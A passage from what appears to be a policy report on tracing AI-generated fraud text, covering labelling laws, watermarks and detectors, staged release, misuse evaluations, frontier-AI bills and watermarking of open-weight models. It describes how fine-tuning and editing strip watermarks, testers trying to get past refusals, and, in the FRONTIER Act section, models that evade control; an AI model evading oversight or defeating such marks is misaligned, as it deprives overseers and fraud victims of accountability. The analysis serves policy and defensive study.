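The Chinese rules also let a provider supply text without the visible label to users who ask for it, if the user agreement makes them responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep logs, including information about who received the text, for at least six months. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to restoring the ability to trace text to a user. The logs cover the people who asked for text that isn't visibly marked as AI-generated, and six months is probably long enough to trace a bank fraud that victims report within weeks. The rules also intrude more on users' privacy than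 the EU code does, because users can't opt out of these records.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 is more limited. It requires providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. The disclosures identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the item itself. Providers must also offer the public a free detector. The penalty for a violation is $5,000 a day. These duties don't cover text, so a company that offers only a text model has nothing to mark under the act, and the act would not require a mark on the scam messages.

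An amendment in 2025 moved the act's starting date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From January 2027, large online platforms must tell users when content carries recognised information about its origin. Websites that let people download generative models must not knowingly offer ones that fail to make the required disclosures. This rule currently affects only models that produce images, video or audio. A similar rule for text would affect some developers of open-weight models by restricting which models these websites can distribute.

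| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is text covered? | Yes; the code sets a threshold of 200 tokens | Yes | No |
| Required hidden mark | Watermark in text; normally metadata and a watermark in other content | Metadata | Disclosure in images, video and audio |
| What the hidden mark identifies | That AI generated or altered the content; in practice, often whose AI | Provider and item | Provider, system, time and item |
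| Public detector | Free in principle; providers can restrict it for plain text | Not required of providers | Free |
| Records of users | Not required | At least six months for content without a visible label | Not required |

China also requires platforms to check uploads. If a file's metadata marks it as AI-generated, the platform has to add a notice for readers. If the metadata is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI output.

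Knott and colleagues recommended a similar duty for social media companies in 2024, provided that reliable detectors are available. Platforms would check every post, label what is AI-generated, and show users fewer posts from accounts that use large amounts of it to attract advertising. They would also remove groups of accounts that a single organisation runs to push AI-generated content for the same purpose. Search engines would hide or demote sites that conceal their use of AI. Newspapers would label AI-generated articles even if an editor had reviewed them, whereas the EU's Article 50(4) does not require this label if a person has reviewed the article and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

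Checking every post requires a much lower error rate than checking one suspicious text. If people write 100 million posts a day without AI, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly label a million of them as AI-generated.

### Honest users carry most of the marks

People who mean to deceive have a reason to remove a watermark or choose an unmarked model, and most other people don't. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model writes 10,000 long texts, 100 of them for fraud. Fraudsters remove the mark from half of theirs, and ordinary editing removes it from 5% of the honest texts. Of the 9,455 texts that still carry a mark, 50, or about 0.5%, are fraudulent, compared with 1% of all the texts the model wrote. In this case, a mark is slight evidence against fraud, because it suggests that nobody tried to hide the source.

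The mark would still connect those 50 texts to a provider, which is what an investigator needs. But honest users have good reason to fear that employers and teachers will wrongly treat the mark itself as suspicious. Analysts at the research firm Gartner, quoted in Information Age, expect that marking may drive some workers to AI tools that their employers have not approved. Those employers would then know less about how their staff use AI, and their confidential data could end up with a provider they never chose.

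Exempting light editing reduces the burden. Knott and colleagues do not want a detector to flag a person's own text because a model tidied it up. They point out that a provider can see the prompt, so when the user did much of the writing, it could leave out the mark or keep the text out of its log. This would be fair to people who wrote their own drafts, but a fraudster could also ask a model to improve the wording of an old script and get unmarked text back.

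### False accusations

Wrongly flagging a text as AI-generated can harm someone who has never used the model. Knott and colleagues regard these false positives as especially harmful and would put more effort into avoiding them than into catching every AI text. They also want providers to check whether a detector wrongly flags some demographic groups more often than others.

They advise schools to treat a match as a reason to talk to the pupil about the essay. This works well when the person is available and can show that they understand what they wrote. It helps less when a platform has automatically demoted someone's post, or when an employer rejects a job applicant without ever saying why.

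Even a correct match can lead to a false accusation, since Claude's mark may appear in a document that Claude only translated. The code allows detectors to report how much of a text came from the model and which parts. That would help more than a yes-or-no answer, but OpenAI's detector only reports whether it found a watermark.

Knott and colleagues argue that restricting AI-generated posts raises fewer concerns about free speech than restricting other posts, because somebody who posts a text that a model wrote from scratch has passed it on but not expressed it. They accept that a person's free speech claim gets stronger as they contribute more to the writing. However, a detector can't measure that contribution well. An immigrant who dictates a complaint about the police in one language and has a model write it up in another has certainly expressed something, but a detector may not reliably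 distinguish the result from a text that the model invented.

### Anonymous sources

Marks could also expose people who need to stay anonymous, depending on what the marks contain. Claude's watermark does not identify the user, as InfoQ (2026) also notes, but metadata can hold far more information. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation, objected that the second draft of the EU code acknowledged privacy concerns in its provisions on watermarks and logs but not in its provision on signed metadata. It did not think general data protection law was enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. The final code encourages providers to leave out privacy-sensitive information, or to store it separately if they have to include it.

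Even an anonymous watermark can help someone searching for a source. Suppose an official leaks a summary of a secret document after having Claude translate it. The government can use a detector to learn that the text probably passed through Claude, then ask one company for its records instead of a dozen. Fraud investigators could narrow their search the same way. Whether the search succeeds depends on what the company has stored and what a court allows, so limits on logs protect this source better than any limit on watermarks. Under the code, providers that keep logs should respect the confidentiality of journalists' sources.

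Journalists face a similar risk when they check a leaked document themselves, because they have to send it to the company that may have generated it. The code requires the provider to delete the text immediately after the test and use it for nothing else, with narrow exceptions such as security.

### Detectors that the public cannot use

Half of the 2023 proposal was free public access to detectors, which providers have mostly withheld for text. OpenAI offers public tools for checking images and audio, but it keeps its text detector off the public web because the detector misses some watermarks and produces false positives. A public detector would also let someone keep editing and retesting a marked text until the detector no longer found the mark.

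A detector restricted to experts is nearly useless to readers who want to know whether a person wrote what they are reading. The nine people who lost their savings could not have checked the message before they paid, although even a public detector would have been little help with only 40 tokens. Restricted access is enough for investigators if the police have it, because they can test the text, get a signed result and take it to the provider. Defendants need access too. The code's list of expert users does not specifically mention defence lawyers, so the accused may have to find a researcher or ask a court before anyone independent can repeat the test.

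## Filing, permission, testing and staged access

Marks, logs and detectors are useful after somebody has misused a model. A provider can act earlier by testing the model for dangerous abilities or releasing it first to a few vetted users. Governments can require these steps, ask for documents, or make release depend on permission. These measures work without tracing a text, which is why Cebrian and colleagues want stricter release controls. But these controls require a difficult judgment about what people will do with a model before they have used it.

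### Staged release

OpenAI tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early LLM. In February it described the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model in November. No law required OpenAI to delay any of these releases.

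Between stages, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for evidence about misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's texts 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and those of the next largest version 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI considered its detector too weak to use alone, and recommended combining detectors with metadata, human judgement and public education.

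By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was only mildly reassuring, because people often can't tell that a machine wrote the text they receive, so much misuse could have gone unnoticed. Staged release therefore depends partly on tracing, since the provider can learn from one stage only what someone notices before the next.

Other people can also cut staged access short. Two graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2 in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released it. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its model LLaMA with approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on several websites (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023).

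When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it staged access by choosing who could use the model first. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave it to companies such as Apple and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. As with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, the company ran the model itself and could withdraw access. Anthropic also had only a short list of customers to check if somebody misused the model.

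The value of such a delay depends on how long it lasts and how well defenders use it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the leading ones. If a rival releases a comparable model after six months, defenders will have had six months to fix the flaws they found. Organisations without early access have to wait for others to find the flaws in their systems.

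### From a test result to a decision

A misuse evaluation leads to a decision in roughly five steps:

1. The developer picks a harm and works out what somebody would need in order to cause it.
2. It sets a threshold, such as enabling a beginner to do something that normally takes an expert.
3. Testers measure what the model can do, ideally with its refusals switched off, and compare this with what people manage without it.
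4. If the model crosses the threshold, testers try to get the same help from the version that the public would use.
5. The developer releases the model, strengthens its safeguards, limits access or holds it back.

OpenAI carried out the third step for biological threats in a study published in January 2024. It gave research tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 25 people in each half, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

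The fourth step also leaves uncertainty. If testers try 300 times to get past the safeguards and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about ten times. This estimate holds only if attackers use the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and some will think of better ones.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own set of rules, requires the company to have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability in certain areas. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, so the ability to write a convincing scam message would not delay a release under these rules.

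Developers also send models to outside testers. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external tests of skills such as planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. OpenAI reported in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, that it had given outside assessors of its o3 model both early versions and the final launch candidates. Access to the final version is important because training after an early test can add abilities or weaken refusals.

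OpenAI also said in its survey response that it had worked with the British and American government testing institutes, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both examine models under voluntary arrangements and cannot forbid a release. In early June 2026, Roll Call reported that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable ones).

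A compulsory test might not give the government more control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The test's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the capacity to finish on time. If five companies each released four models a year and each test occupied one team for six weeks, CAISI would need at least three teams to keep up. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, a government service might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

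### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates leading models. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to study the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks.

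Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions. An early result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed.

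*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence for the job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. SE Gyges' most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

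OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays to publication. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a release.

The evaluators are also of limited use against fraud because of what they study. METR's October assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which has little to do with scam messages. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Solaiman, now Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access.

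### What a test of the model cannot see

All of these tests are based on the assumption that safety is a property of the model itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. They argue that misuse usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email can look just like a normal email about an urgent deadline, because the malicious part is on the web page it links to. A model therefore couldn't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write normal ones.

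Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests for a security notice from a bank, 50 of them from fraudsters. If the model can't tell which are fraudulent and refuses them all, it turns away 199 honest requests for every fraudulent one. In the running example, the request contains a clue, since real banks don't tell customers to move their savings to a "safe account". But the fraudster can ask for an ordinary notice and add that instruction by hand.

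Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts on social media did 50 times more to increase vaccine hesitancy than false ones. A propagandist could have a model summarise real news accurately, then add the misleading context without the model's help. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material.

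Safety engineers have long assessed systems for the setting in which they will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. But work on the safety of leading LLMs usually considers dangers that don't depend on a specific application, such as instructions for making bombs.

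Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also favour monitoring hosted services for misuse. A model has to assess each request as it arrives, but an analyst may have hundreds of requests from one account and may be able to compare them with an attack that has already happened. This is nearly the opposite of Cebrian and colleagues' advice to move from identification after the fact to safeguards beforehand. Monitoring is a good approach where a provider keeps account records, but it cannot help when a fraudster runs a model at home.

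They would still test models, mainly to give defenders early warning. For example, they wanted warning of models that could automate a whole cyberattack, from researching the victims to hiding the traces. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 came close to this. They would have outsiders do the testing, because a developer that discovers a use it cannot prevent then has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. They think these tests should cover more than what a model knows. They criticised OpenAI's biological study for measuring access to information when an attacker would also need a laboratory, equipment and materials.

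Supporters of thresholds can accept much of this argument. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself acknowledges that harm may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see. A threshold applies to abilities that few people have and that could cause enormous harm, such as designing a biological weapon, and testers can check for these without predicting who will use the model. Refusing 199 honest biologists to stop one attacker may be worthwhile if that attacker could kill thousands of people, but refusing 199 honest bank employees to stop one fraudster probably isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar trade-off when they call it worthwhile for a model to refuse to generate any nude images, although the model cannot determine whether the person shown has agreed.

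*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Vetted access combines the two. When a biologist shows proof of employment, the provider gains some of the context missing from the request, so it can help the biologist while still refusing people it hasn't vetted.

The threshold argument is convincing for rare skills but weak for ordinary fraud. Anyone who has received a genuine message from a bank can write a passable imitation, so no test of writing ability will separate dangerous models from safe ones.

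### Filing and permission in China, India and the EU

China requires a filing before many services open to the public. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The measures don't apply to models that an organisation develops and uses without offering them to the public in China.

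A 2024 technical standard set out the assessment's requirements. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of test questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The list of unacceptable content began with political offences and included discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A national standard replaced the 2024 standard in November 2025.

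China's procedure is formally a filing, but in practice it works much like a permit, because a service that needs one cannot lawfully launch until the regulator accepts the filing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the procedure. China also has other rules aimed at tracing misuse, including identity checks on users and, in some cases, a requirement to keep logs for six months.

India briefly asked platforms both to get permission for some AI models and to make synthetic content traceable. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told them to label synthetic material that could be used as misinformation, or to embed a permanent identifier that could help trace it to the tool or the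 user. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done.

The advisory did not explain what counted as unreliable, which tests a model had to pass or how long a decision would take. Start-ups and investors objected, and a minister replied within days that the advisory was meant for large platforms. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and let platforms offer unreliable models if they warned users about them. The ministry kept the identifiers, which were intended for tracing, and asked that the metadata also make it possible to identify a user who altered the material. Rules in force since February 2026 require labels on synthetic images, audio and video, but do not restore the permission requirement.

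The EU requires notification rather than permission. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on marking, agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of launch.

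These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can fine a provider or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it does not approve models in advance. A recall works for a hosted model, but for downloadable weights it mainly stops new downloads from the original source.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

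California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, to publish a report when they release a new one. The largest developers must also publish their safety rules and follow them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not give any official the power to approve or block a model. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a related law, SB 315.

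Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on frontier AI died in the state senate after the administration in Washington sent a letter opposing it. The White House has also been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release (DLA Piper, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it.

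| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow safety rules; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier with continuous access to unredacted records |

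A developer can release a model without approval. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The developer can challenge the order at an expedited hearing and then in court, and the Secretary has to justify it. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, more than twice the average daily revenue of a company that barely qualifies for the top tier.

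The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must involve weapons, a model that evades control, or serious wrongdoing by a model without meaningful human oversight. That last category includes theft by false pretence, so an autonomous agent that defrauded people of $1 billion in a single incident could qualify, but a fraudster with nine victims would not.

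The bill also adopts part of the objection about context by excluding harm from information that people can find elsewhere and harm to which the model made no material contribution. Verifiers ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is a looser standard than it may first appear. On a simple reading, a model with $20 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage.

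Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft's thresholds for blocking a model are more than $1 billion in damages or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, much like the FRONTIER Act's. The procedure is very different, because the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

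Going to court first protects companies from an arbitrary or political order, and Hashim thinks Anthropic has this in mind because the executive branch has targeted it before. But the model could stay in use while the judge considers the evidence. The FRONTIER Act's sequence seems better for an imminent risk, because people could die during a court case and a mistaken preliminary order would expire after 45 days.

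The drafts also differ on who checks the companies. Anthropic's draft requires evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but not to hold a licence. The companies may pay them as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. But Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and automated AI research.

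Both proposals would override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, the company's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Of the measures in the next table, only India's advisories had tracing among their express aims.

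| Measure | Before or at release | What can stop a model | Tracing among its aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Security assessment and filing | The regulator can refuse the filing | No |
| India, 1 March 2024 | Permission for unreliable models | The government could refuse | Yes, through identifiers |
| India, 15 March 2024 | Warning to users | No new power | Yes, through identifiers |
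| EU systemic-risk duties | Notification, tests and documents | The Commission can order a recall | No |
| California's SB 53 | Published report | No power to block | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Published report | An order from the Secretary of Commerce | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic outside evaluation | A federal court order | No |

### Licences and market concentration

Anderljung and colleagues considered a stronger measure, requiring developers to get a government licence before releasing a frontier model widely. A developer would have to show that it had met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. Governments might also license development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and staff may already be using it. They compared development licences to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States.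 A regulator could refuse a licence or revoke it later.

One of the paper's reasons is similar to the argument from untraceable harm. It warns that models can spread rapidly, "making accountability difficult", and reach criminals and hostile governments that no regulator controls. This concern is about who obtains the model, so it would remain even if investigators could identify the source of every text. The paper also reserves licences for the most dangerous activities and says that they could be too heavy a burden for the models available in 2023.

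Critics worry that licences would protect the largest companies from competition. Jeremy Howard, who later opposed SB 1047, argued in a 2023 essay that strict controls on development would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build the best models. *Frontier AI Regulation* had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could benefit from rules that kept rivals out. The paper acknowledges that regulation can strengthen established companies, and that regulators with too little expertise may come to depend on the industry. It proposes subsidies for smaller developers and limits on staff moving between regulators and the companies they oversee.

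Fixed compliance costs burden small developers more than large ones. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million, they would equal 0.5% of spending for a developer that spends $1 billion, but would take a quarter of the money of a start-up with $20 million. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by applying its expensive requirements only to companies that spend at least $1 billion. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supporters said this would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

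Spending thresholds can miss dangerous models built by small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer below the $1 billion line would have to publish a report on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but would need neither an audit nor a verifier. Below 10²⁶ operations, it would have no duties under the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor call that figure rather arbitrary, and better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Officials would have to consider such advances when they review the thresholds, but could only raise the figures. If a developer built an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

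Licensing the verifiers instead of the developers creates a smaller version of the same dispute. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects competition between licensed verifiers to reward quality, because the Commerce Department could revoke a careless verifier's licence. It also observes that no developer will want a verifier known for being slow. A careful verifier may well be slow, and the bill lets developers choose whom to hire. The bill requires annual reports to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry, but having a regulator assign verifiers to companies would remove much of the pressure to be lenient.

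## Models whose weights anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a recall order has no effect on copies people have already downloaded. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, the developer also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, repair safeguards as weaknesses emerge and choose who has access. Nor can it rely on usage logs or sampling-time watermarks, because users can run the model with their own software.

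The argument for acting before release is strongest for open-weight models, because publication is the last step the developer controls. Suppose misuse of a model causes $10 million of harm a month and the developer notices after two months. If the model is hosted, withdrawing it limits the harm to about $20 million. If people have the weights and misuse them for two years, the harm reaches $240 million, so a test that would have revealed the danger before release is worth twelve times as much. This example uses invented figures and assumes that the people misusing the model have no good substitute.

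### From one download to many models

People alter open-weight models mostly for ordinary reasons. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, so a large model fits on a cheaper computer. Pruning sets the less important weights to zero. Merging combines the weights of related models to get their skills in one model. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) identified these and fine-tuning as the main kinds of change. They cited almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, as evidence that people often share edited versions.

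A model could reach the fraudster in the running example as follows.

| Step | What happens to the weights | Records that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a model | Nothing yet | The release page, the licence and a hash of the file |
| A volunteer uploads a smaller copy | Quantisation | The volunteer's account and a page naming the original |
| Somebody else uploads a combination of that copy and a related model | Merging | The uploader's account and, if the uploader lists them, both parent models |
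| The fraudster downloads the combination and trains it on old scam messages | Fine-tuning | The site's download log, if it keeps one, and files on the fraudster's computer |
| The fraudster sends 500 messages | Nothing | Telephone and bank records |

A model file's hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the hash. Records of which model was derived from which depend on what each uploader chose to write. Comparing the models' weights gives much better evidence that one was derived from another than any text does, but the police can do this only once they have the fraudster's computer.

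### Marks trained into the weights

A developer can try to build the watermark into the model itself. In one method, the developer trains the version intended for release to imitate the word choices of a model that writes with a green-list watermark. The released model favours the green words without special software. Another method, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights and later tests whether a text reflects those additions.

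Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether such marks survive the changes users commonly make. They marked a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and altered it in various ways. Each altered version then continued news articles, producing 100 texts of 200 tokens each. The table gives the share of these texts in which the detector found the mark, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Change to the marked model | Imitated green list | GaussMark |
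|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits per weight | 98% | 97% |
| Half the weights pruned | 100% | 97% |
| Merged in equal parts with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

(The pruning row is for a method called WANDA, and both fine-tuning rows are for training that adjusted all the weights.)

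Quantisation and pruning barely affected the watermarks, because both are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning weakened them far more. After the longer training on web text, the marked model's text was only about four times as likely as other text to test positive for the imitated green list (22% compared with 5%). With 100 texts per test, these rates could be off by up to about ten percentage points, but the watermark would still be unreliable.

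Longer training on watermarked text makes the watermark somewhat more likely to survive fine-tuning. In a second experiment, with a small GPT-2-type model, Gloaguen and colleagues implanted the mark using 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found the mark in 84% of texts, compared with 73% for the standard method. The gain is modest for 225 times as much data, and the longer training would be expensive to repeat on a large model.

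Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, report better results from changing only a model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for each token. The developer prepares a fixed set of green lists, and the altered layer raises the scores of tokens on one list or another depending on the meaning of the text so far. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so the same lists tend to apply. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised 91% of paraphrased texts from Llama 2 and 79% of those from Mistral 7B.

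Fine-tuning weakened this mark too. After Bakshi and colleagues trained the marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, the detector found the mark in all of the model's news-style texts but in only 70% of its answers to instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues had already found that training a marked model on mathematics weakened the mark fastest in mathematical text. A fraudster who fine-tuned a model on scam messages would therefore weaken the mark most in scam messages, the very texts police would need to trace.

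OpenStamp also works only if the developer has never published the original weights, since anyone with both versions could work out the mark. It therefore can't be used on open-weight models already in circulation. Detecting the mark requires comparing the probabilities that the marked and unmarked models assign to the text, so outsiders have to rely on the developer to do it. The score for unmarked text also varies with who or what wrote it. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no general false-positive rate, which a court would need.

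### Base models and the sites that host them

Knott and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the licences of the main base models require users to keep any support for detection. Such a licence could also require anyone who publishes a modified version to name the parent model and pass on the same terms. A company that sells a product based on the model has a name and assets, so it has good reason to comply. But a licence will not deter a fraudster, who is already committing a crime.

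Honest companies may also need help to comply, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a watermark. *WAPITI* (2024) proposes editing the weights of fine-tuned models to transfer the base model's watermark to them while preserving their new skills. A developer could offer this as a service to companies that build on its model, but private copies would remain unmarked.

Hosting sites could check whether uploaded models keep the mark, which is easier than tracing a text. Suppose a site generates 100 texts with a newly uploaded model and runs the developer's detector on them. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts, it should flag about five from an unrelated model, with a standard deviation of 2.2. It would flag about 22 from a descendant whose mark had faded to the 22% in the table, nearly eight standard deviations more. A mark too faint to identify the source of one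 message can therefore still show which model an upload came from, provided the 5% rate holds for other models' writing.

The amount of computation would be manageable. If 200,000 models each wrote 100 texts of 200 tokens, they would produce 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of Krishna and colleagues' estimate of ChatGPT's monthly output in 2023. California already makes sites responsible for some of the image, audio and video generators they distribute, and a similar law for text could build on such checks.

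Lawmakers could also require sites to verify uploaders and record downloads. Police could use these records to find suspects if 40 people had downloaded a version fine-tuned for scams, but the records would be much less useful if a million people had downloaded a popular base model. They would also show what honest researchers were interested in, and people could avoid being recorded by getting the files from a friend or finding an unofficial copy, like those of LLaMA that appeared in 2023.

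### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to publish a model that knows less about causing serious harm, instead of making misuse easier to trace. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by removing biology texts related to biological weapons from a model's training data. They were mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and AISI.

A program first searched every document for listed terms. One version of the filter removed every document with two or more of them, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

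O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original test was a poor measure of knowledge, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. Their general abilities showed no apparent decline.

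They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Someone with more money could train them for longer, according to the paper. Good training material may be the bigger obstacle, since the dataset and the test together cost their creators over $200,000 to build.

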